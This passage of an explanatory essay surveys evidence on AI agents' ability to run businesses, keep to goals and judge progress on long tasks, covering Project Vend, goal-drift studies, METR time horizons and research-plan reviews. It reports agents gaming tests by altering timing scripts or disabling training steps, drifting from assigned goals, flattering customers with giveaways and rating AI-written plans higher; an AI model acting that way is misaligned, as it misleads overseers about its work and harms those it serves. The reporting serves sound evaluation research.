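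GLM-5.3-Flash made a mistake that is harder to classify. On day 163 it requested four units for each of four machines when only three units were left. It noticed the error and sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them the same way. It could have lost the earlier exchange when the harness shortened its history, or it could have still had the exchange and failed to learn from it.

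In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45, although several agents had improved on individual measures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, raised its gross profit, but extra spending on storage and visits cancelled most of the gain. A manager who watched only gross profit would have seen progress. Shi and colleagues caution that the weather, the holidays and the stock on hand also differed between the two periods, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn.

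### Claude runs a real shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent chose the products, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

The shop lost money. Employees persuaded Claudius to stock tungsten cubes, which it sold well below cost, and to hand out discounts and free items. It also passed up easy profits, such as a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discounts, then offered them again within days. In the bad bargains, Claudius seems to have put pleasing the customer it was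 talking to ahead of its assigned goal of making a profit. It might also have brought back the discounts because it forgot its decision to end them. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius, and attributed the failures partly to the setup and partly to the model.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the company switched its agent, Claudius, to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The company also gave Claudius a database of customers and orders, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser, reminders, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. Under a new procedure, Claudius had to research both the price and the delivery date of a new product before quoting either. Prices rose, promised delivery times grew longer, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

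The model, the tools and the instructions changed over the same period, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the improvement. Anthropic names the forced procedure as one of the most effective changes and compares it to the institutional memory of a bureaucracy. An inventory that displays the cost of a cube removes one reason for selling it at a loss, whichever model is used. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing for bargains, which would have helped profits even if the agent had stayed the same.

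The improved shop was still easy to exploit. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run their own tests. In one, an agent that started with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Anthropic suspects that much of the problem comes from training models to be helpful, which leads them to make business decisions as a friend would.

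In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and try to make money from real customers. Each of the 15 businesses listed has lost between $18 and $503, and together they have made 12 sales. New businesses commonly lose money at first, so this is weak evidence about how well the models would manage an established one.

### Managing other agents

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage the shop. Cash set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. The measures Cash was watching improved. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the shop gave away money in other ways, as Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. At times the two agents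 spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

Anthropic thinks the manager may have held the business back. The manager and the agent it supervised ran on the same model and shared its blind spots, as one would expect when a planner and its evaluator are not independent. A third agent, which designed and sold merchandise, did better, and Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear division of work. The same shop was not run without these agents for comparison, so these are impressions from a single case.

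Tests of office work give a little more evidence, although most of them measure whether an agent completes a task someone else defined. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm released in late 2024, agents had to get information from colleagues played by other models. The best agent at the time completed 24% of 175 tasks. In one case, an agent could not find the person it had to ask, so it gave another user that person's name, which satisfied the wording of the subgoal but brought it no closer to the information.

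*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 led two current office tests but resolved only 43.5% of the business workflows in Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 26.2% of the tasks in AutomationBench. An agent might fail such a workflow by misusing a tool or by losing track of a deadline, and the score does not show which. Neither test includes a project in which several people or agents depend on one another for months. There is still little evidence about that kind of coordination beyond cases like Anthropic's shop.

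### Drifting away from the assigned goal

An agent that spends a long time on a subgoal may come to treat it as the goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gives the example of a literature review, which is useful only because it helps complete a research project. In the hospital, an agent might spend two months getting access to records and then keep improving the data when it should be talking to the nurses.

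Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether agents keep to their goal in a stock-trading simulation. The agent's instructions gave it one objective, and later messages pressed it toward a competing one. In a harder version, the agent first pursued an instrumental goal and then had to return to its main one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some degree. Stating the goal more forcefully nearly eliminated drift in one setting, but was not enough when the agent had switched goals.

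Arike and colleagues concluded that drift comes more from the agent continuing a pattern than from the instructions being far back in the text. In one test, they replaced the whole instrumental phase with one long message that repeated a single token. The instructions were still far back, but the agent had no earlier behaviour of its own to copy, and it drifted less. In another, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences. Drift was then higher, and highest in the models that had drifted most in the original test. These results resemble those of the running-total experiments, in which a record full of errors led to more errors. They also suggest that the agent failed to prioritise its instructions, which were still in the context but influenced it less than its habits did.

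Those models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the test with newer models, which had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, and found that they kept to the goal well even under pressure. But when they received the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. Many long projects involve such handovers, for example when a company replaces the model halfway through.

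A model that reads such a record might also infer, sometimes correctly, that somebody has changed the goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that an agent that never drifts might resist people who have good reason to correct it.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

An agent can also do poorly at a task even though it is capable of doing better. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from blocks of unknown height. The model could measure the blocks, but each measurement contained random error, so estimating the heights well meant measuring every block several times and taking the average. The model then had to work out which blocks to use and stack them.

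The researchers tested these abilities separately, and from the results they calculated how well each model would do on the whole task if it made full use of them. In simplified form, the measure is

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

where R is the result, such as the height of the tower. Suppose random choices give a height of 10, full use of a model's abilities would give 20, and the model builds to 17. Its goal-directedness is 0.7, however good or bad it is at measuring. Most of the models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored below 1. A given model's score was fairly similar across tasks, and prompts that urged it to try harder made only a moderate difference.

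The models have since been superseded. Doing three things together also requires a model to keep track of all of them, which the separate tests don't measure, so some of the shortfall may come from losing track and not from lack of effort. Still, the method helps address a question the vending scores don't answer, which is whether an agent that doesn't count its stock is able to, and the remedy depends on the answer.

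### Failures that differ from run to run

The same model with the same instructions can run a business for months in one attempt and close it after 18 days in the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether such inconsistency grows as models reason for longer. They had models attempt the same tasks many times and divided the error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to another. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

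$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

Incoherence is near 0 for an agent that picks the same overpriced supplier in every run, and near 1 for an agent that makes a different mistake each time. On science questions, programming tasks and other tests, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more consistent than small models, and sometimes less.

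This doesn't mean longer reasoning makes models worse. Incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise while the total error falls. Models also tend to reason longer when they are struggling, which could explain part of the relationship. The models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, are from 2025.

Averaging or selecting among several attempts reduces variance but not bias, so the right remedy depends on which is the problem. In AutoVend, Kimi K3's final assets varied by 46% of their average from run to run, so an owner who could rerun the half-year and keep the best attempt would gain a lot. Claude Sonnet 5.5's final assets varied by only 11%, and their average was less than half the textbook program's. More attempts would help it little, since it ran the business poorly in much the same way each time.

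## Measuring the length of task that agents complete

The balance of a vending business can't be compared with a score on a programming test, so neither shows how much agents have improved in general. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, puts different tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. An agent's time horizon is the length of task on this scale that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The measure first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR chose task length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out single steps, according to its post of the same title (2025).

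The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. METR wants tasks that are harder to split up, such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

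### Timing people, then agents

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally receive the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another person four hours counts as a two-hour task. If METR has no successful timed attempt, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes after consulting an expert.

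The agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses natural logarithms, which changes only the size of b.

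Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025 that newer ones have replaced, can serve as an example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so

$$b=\frac{\ln 4}{\log_2 289-\log_2 27}\approx\frac{1.386}{3.42}\approx 0.41$$

For a 16-hour task, or 960 minutes, the curve then gives

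$$p\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{0.41\times 1.73}}\approx 0.33$$

The 33% success rate is calculated from the two published horizons rather than measured by METR. With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

Success falls more gradually here than it would if the risk of a fatal error were the same in every minute. Under that assumption, an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and would complete 10% of 16-hour tasks. One likely reason is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard for a model. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt is therefore useful mainly on the last group.

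### The series and its margins of error

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates of task length as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Based on these rounded figures, the estimates doubled about every 4.7 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, and about every 3.4 months from o1 onward.

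The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs both tasks that a model can complete and tasks that it can't to find the model's limit, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the collection. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

The estimate for Opus 4.5 had the same problem. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a forum post, quotes METR's interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes and its warning that the upper end probably does not reflect the model's real ability. A commenter points out that the model completed a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16. The fitted curve would give a success rate of about 58% for a task in the middle of the first range. With so few long tasks, the choice of tasks can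 easily produce such a reversal. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger collection, which increases the total from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

The shape of the curve also affects the results. METR changed its data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was strictly better than its real performance, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The 50% horizon fell because the model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, which made it reach 50% at a longer task length.

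The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out a reduction of zero or 60%. It considers the selection of tasks an even larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

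### Tasks as long as a working week

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, had already suggested that the evaluation team might struggle to build software tasks long enough to measure agents through the end of the year. The post cites agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The agents' results were imperfect, but better than expected from their measured horizons.

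METR released an update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) test public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgment, on which the models did worse.

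*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase each year. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, that rate gives about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. A working week is therefore close to what the earlier trend would have predicted, but the tasks changed, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

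Errors in METR's estimates of human times become a bigger concern as tasks get longer, because timing several experts on a week of work is expensive and some will not finish. If estimates for week-long tasks are as rough as those in the earlier collection, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take between 10 and 160 hours. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but consistently overestimating the length of long tasks would make both the horizon and its growth look larger than they are.

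### Passing the test by cheating

An agent can get a passing score without doing the task. For example, an agent that has to make a program run faster could alter the script that measures the running time so that it reports a shorter time. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, and several people review the suspicious ones before it finalizes the scores.

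METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depends on how the evaluator scores cheating. In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a slope of 0.41, these rates correspond to horizons of about 8, 26 and 67 hours.

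When a model cheats on some tasks, counting those runs as failures assumes it could not have done the tasks honestly, which may be wrong. Discarding the runs assumes the remaining tasks are typical, although a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Counting them as successes measures how well the model satisfies the test, whether or not it reaches the goal the test was meant to represent.

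Cheating is a serious fault in an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent can't judge progress. An agent that alters the timing script has to work out what the test measures, and it may estimate its chance of passing very accurately, even though it is pursuing a different goal from the one it was given.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers work that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times from internal measurements of how its researchers use the agents.

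TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the successes as tasks completed without human intervention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers OpenAI's September report, says that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one intervention.

Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's figures, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range, gives rough 50% time horizons of 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every five months, though this estimate uses only two success rates at each date. A 40-hour working week is about 18 times as long as the October horizon.

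Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs trained models for users. TechRadar also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Monitoring is the closest of these tasks to judging progress, because the agent has to notice when a training run is going badly. But a training run constantly produces new measurements, and someone has usually decided in advance which ones matter. The hospital project has no comparable stream of results. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter than coding tasks, which would raise their success rate.

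OpenAI also found that agents still had difficulty with research judgment and with planning experiments, and that work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct. In the September data, researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. This doesn't show that agents plan badly, since researchers may prefer to set the direction themselves.

### Disputes over the tasks and the people

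The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's chart says almost nothing about whether models could replace human workers. Witkin draws on differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself had listed:

- A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments.
- The agent does not have to cooperate or compete with other agents.
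- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them.

The hospital project differs from METR's tasks in all these respects. An agent that offends the nurses in the first week can't undo that the way a programmer can restore a saved version of the code.

METR also scored its longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that make work resemble hard real-world tasks. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its headline result. The percentage is now out of date, but METR still says in its current guidance that the tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

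Witkin also criticises the human completion times. By his count, the 97 tasks that supply most of the original chart had 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task, largely from people recruited through the professional networks of METR's employees. METR paid them by the hour, which could encourage slow work, but it also paid a bonus for success and a larger one for being the fastest on the task. The larger bonus was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent, so on a task averaging four hours, someone who worked an extra hour gained one hour's pay but risked losing a bonus worth four. This gave people a reason to hurry, although those with no hope of being fastest had less of one.

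If the human times are all too long by the same factor, every time horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time is unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length. METR's analysis of noise suggests that the error may grow for the longest tasks, so the objection matters more for recent models than for older ones.

Another of Witkin's objections is that models may have seen some solutions during training. METR tested this by excluding every task with public material, about 15% of the larger collection. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few tasks on improving machine-learning programs accounted for nearly all of this drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and the model is also strong on similar work elsewhere. METR therefore suspects that the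 drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

### Whether half is enough

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% bar because few employers would accept a worker who fails half of their tasks. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect agent can score at most 99%. The curve for Opus 4.5 would give a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure depends almost entirely on a few failures on trivial tasks.

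METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This supports the trend but does not show whether a user can rely on an agent. An agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful if someone can check its result in five minutes and discard the failures, but it may be useless if checking takes as long as doing the work or if a failure harms patients.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam compares METR's chart with data from AI companies. He estimates that the real tasks agents complete with 80% success are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. The task lengths predicted from the models' scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

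These predicted horizons were not measured on METR's tasks. Naam gives four hours as the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Some of that gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a task, whom it compares to a new hire or freelancer. Naam cites estimates that someone familiar with the work could be up to ten times faster. At that speed, an experienced OpenAI researcher could finish a task in 16 minutes that takes two hours and 40 minutes on METR's scale. The remaining gap could come from messier work, stricter standards or differences between the models.

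Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. Extending the same rough curves from the November success rates to 80% gives a horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. This may be because agents improved mainly on longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. But 80% is far outside the range of success rates used for this calculation, and researchers gave agents harder work as the year went on, which would hide some of the improvement.

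Naam's evidence is a good reason not to equate a week on METR's chart with a week of work at a company. It is weaker evidence that benchmark progress doesn't carry over to such work, since OpenAI's success rates also rose substantially. METR itself expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### What a long horizon shows about judging progress

An agent is very unlikely to complete a week-long task by luck, because it has to remember what it has tried, abandon approaches that do not work and choose what to do next thousands of times. Success on such a task is therefore evidence against the claim that language models have no basis for judging progress, at least where the feedback is good.

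It is less clear how much of the judgment comes from the model. In METR's usual tasks, someone else has chosen the goal, defined success and written a test for it. If the agent can run similar tests as it works, the results may make up for poor judgment, as they seem to have done for the software agents Rahman and colleagues studied.

The time horizon also doesn't measure whether an agent knows which of its attempts succeeded. Suppose two agents each complete 50 of 100 week-long tasks. The first reports success every time, and the second correctly identifies its 50 failures. Both have a 50% horizon of a week. If a person needs a day to check each result, the first agent's owner spends 100 days finding the 50 successes, while the second agent's owner could stop checking once that agent's reports had proved reliable. METR's setup could measure this difference if the agent had to predict whether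 it would succeed before the program scored the run.

Part of the hospital project would fit well into METR's collection. An agent could receive one year's records and have to build a model that ranks the next year's patients by risk better than the hospital's existing rule does. A program could score the model, and several statisticians could attempt the task to establish how long it takes people. An agent with a horizon of a week might well succeed, and correctly report that it had, without having to ask whether the hospital needed a better ranking.

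## Choosing research questions and judging results

Someone who had asked whether the hospital needed a better ranking might have dropped the prediction model in the first month and spent the time on the nurses. Researchers make many such choices, including which question to pick, which experiment would answer it, and whether the finding matters or is an accident of the data. These are judgment tasks, meaning there is no clear, fast way to check success, so experts or later events have to settle it.

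Testing a model's research judgment against later events takes a long time. If 30% of the projects chosen by a scientist succeeded and 40% of those chosen by a model did, the improvement would be valuable. But by the usual statistical standards, a tester would need the results of roughly 350 projects chosen by each to detect it reliably. Most testers therefore ask experts to rate a model's ideas, plans or verdicts instead. Ratings arrive within days, but the raters can be wrong about what will turn out to be useful.

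### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article describes two of the judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared the models' performance with people's.

Designing an evaluation requires a sense of what is worth knowing, since a precise test can measure something irrelevant to any decision. The designer also has to foresee how a model might pass without the ability the test is meant to measure.

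METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In the same account, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar was a minimum standard of quality, because a sound design may still not be worth building, perhaps because existing tests already cover the same ability. If the bar meant usefulness, the statements conflict. The significance of finding no useful designs also depends on how many the staff read. If one design in ten were useful, a batch of ten would contain no useful designs about a third of the time.

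The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A clearly written argument can fail at a single step, and no experiment will expose the error. But philosophers disagree about which arguments are good, so a model scored on its agreement with expert raters can lose marks for an unusual opinion as well as for a poor one. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

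METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found a similar weakness. Agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or a model of what an adversary would do. The evidence included eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Yet agents could recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code, a task that would take a person weeks. That task has a fixed target, because the original program determines what the copy should do.

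### Thirty-two research plans

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, compared research plans written by people and by models. Experts wrote a title, background and goal for each of eight real projects, such as a search for galaxies whose central black hole is switching on or off. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page plan. Students from outside the specific field gave the same material to mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek with a fixed prompt and kept the first answer.

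This produced eight human plans and 24 AI plans in the same format. The researchers had ChatGPT correct the spelling and grammar of the human plans so that mistakes would not reveal who wrote them. Four human reviewers, all senior scientists who co-wrote the paper, scored every plan from 1 to 5 on four aspects without knowing who had written it. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, did the same. The table shows how many points higher, on average, each scored the AI plans than the human plans.

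| Aspect | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | +0.08 | +1.13 | +1.21 |
| Suitability of the methods | −0.26 | +0.58 | +0.75 |
| Planning of data, tools and computing | +0.17 | +1.21 | +1.13 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risks | −0.07 | +0.58 | +0.67 |
| Average of all four | −0.01 | +0.88 | +0.94 |

The human reviewers saw no overall difference between the AI and human plans, while both models scored the AI plans almost a full point higher. The gap in the models' scores was largest for clear structure and detailed lists of resources. It was smaller for methods and feasibility, which matter more to whether a project works and on which the human reviewers slightly preferred the human plans. Both models gave ChatGPT's plans the highest average score, so their scores don't simply reflect a bias toward their own maker's work. The human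 reviewers gave ChatGPT's plans the lowest average.

Reviewers also had to guess whether a human or an AI had written each plan. The human reviewers were right about 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, and the two models were right about all 32. The models listed round-number timelines, generic choices of data and a boilerplate step about risks as signs of AI authorship. Many scientists would call these weaknesses, yet the models gave higher marks to the plans that had them. The scoring guide may be partly responsible, since it asks for a plan that addresses risks, and a boilerplate step can meet that requirement if it is read literally. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified only 67% of the AI plans and still scored them about half a point higher than the human ones, so a model can prefer AI plans without recognising all of them.

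Liu and colleagues call this preference a pro-AI bias. That is plausible, but nobody carried out the plans, so there is no independent evidence of which reviewers judged better. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another. With only eight human plans, the study could also have missed a real difference of almost half a point in either direction.

The equal averages also hide large differences between projects. The human reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, while the models preferred the AI plans in all eight. The AI plans did best against thin human plans. One human plan, for a study of merging black holes, scored only 2.4. Across projects, the AI plans' advantage correlated at −0.95 with the human plan's score. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the advantage is the AI score minus the human score. If the two scores were uncorrelated and varied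 equally, the correlation would still be about −0.71. Even so, the result shows that the comparison depends heavily on how much effort a few people put into a one-page plan.

People supplied all eight research questions, so the experiment did not test whether models can choose a worthwhile one. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which expert reviewers rated language models' ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas but somewhat less feasible, though a novel idea can still be useless.

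In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in which agents went beyond planning and did the engineering on unpublished research questions. The original authors rejected the resulting papers. They knew the questions unusually well, though they may have favoured their own way of answering them. The cases show that an agent can complete the technical work without producing research that a specialist would accept, but two cases are too few to show how often such papers fail.

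### The price of a one-percent gain

Ratings are less important when a program can measure the result. METR used such a case for a measure called the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. If A(x) is the improvement an agent achieves for x dollars and H(x) is what people achieve for the same amount, the expenditure horizon x* satisfies

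$$A(x^*) = H(x^*)$$

The agent is better value than people below this budget and worse value above it. The costs include labour, running the model and the computing power for experiments.

METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave estimates of about 16 hours of work for each one-percent gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

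METR considers this figure very uncertain, and a rough calculation supports that caution. The volunteers' 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 successive gains of one percent, which would cost nearly $900,000 at that rate, but METR estimates the total human effort at only $250,000. The early gains may have been much easier.

The agents started from a record set in March 2026, when volunteers had already found the easy improvements, and each run had a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the human rate of improvement per dollar, these gains would have cost about $2,500 and $3,750. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so people still achieved more for the money beyond a few thousand dollars.

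GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to have made progress, but METR checked their gains carefully and found they were random noise. It is easy to mistake noise for progress. Suppose an agent tries 20 changes that do nothing, and chance makes each measured speed vary with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The best of the 20 will look about 0.9% faster on average. An agent that keeps that change has made no progress, even though it measured a gain. To avoid this mistake, the agent would have to distrust a good result and rerun the change several times, which costs money and may leave it with nothing to report.

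The people in the contest also failed often, telling METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, so a high failure rate does not by itself indicate poor judgment. The quality of the agents' ideas is more informative. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of them could in principle become part of the project, and particularly liked a low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5, but described most of the rest as adjusting parameters. Some agents also cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end, which improved the measured time but would be useless in practice.

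METR did not test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or later models, which may do considerably better. It also did not measure people and agents working together. A researcher who knew when to use an agent could in theory get more done for the same money than a researcher or an agent working alone. But The Decoder notes that people with AI did worse than people without it in some of METR's earlier work.

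### Proofs that a program can check

A correct result in mathematics leaves no such doubt about noise. Finding a proof can take decades, but once someone has written it in Lean, a language for formal proofs, a program can check every step. *AI #196*, a November 2026 newsletter by thezvi, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* also mentions that AI helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. These are commentators' accounts, which are thin evidence for results this important. But they raise the question of how much of the success the verifier accounts for whenever a model helps to find a long proof and a program verifies it.

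Like the validity checker in LLM-Modulo, Lean rejects every faulty argument, so nobody has to trust the model's opinion of its own work. The model can also learn from the rejections, both during a search and in training. The shortened proof is especially easy to judge because Lean either accepts or rejects it and anyone can count its lines, so nobody has to decide whether it explains the theorem better.

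But Lean can confirm only that an intermediate result is true, not that it helps prove the theorem. Suppose a proof needs 20 intermediate results in sequence, and at each step ten true statements look promising but only one leads to the theorem. Someone who picked at random would have to search among 10²⁰ combinations. A system that finds such a proof must therefore have some way to judge which results are worth pursuing. That judgment could come from the model or from its human partner, and a very large search can replace part of it. To the extent that it came from the model, it is strong evidence against the claim that language models have no basis for judging progress.

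These proofs provide much less evidence about how well models choose research questions. Mathematicians decided long ago that the Riemann Hypothesis was important, so no model had to recognise that a proof of it would be a major result. People also have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, since Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written.

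The NanoGPT speedrun contest also had a fixed target, though its results were noisier, and agents made only small gains. So a fixed target does not guarantee progress. The comparison is loose, though, because its agents were older models with $10,000 each, working on something people had already been improving for almost two years.

### Faster research at Anthropic

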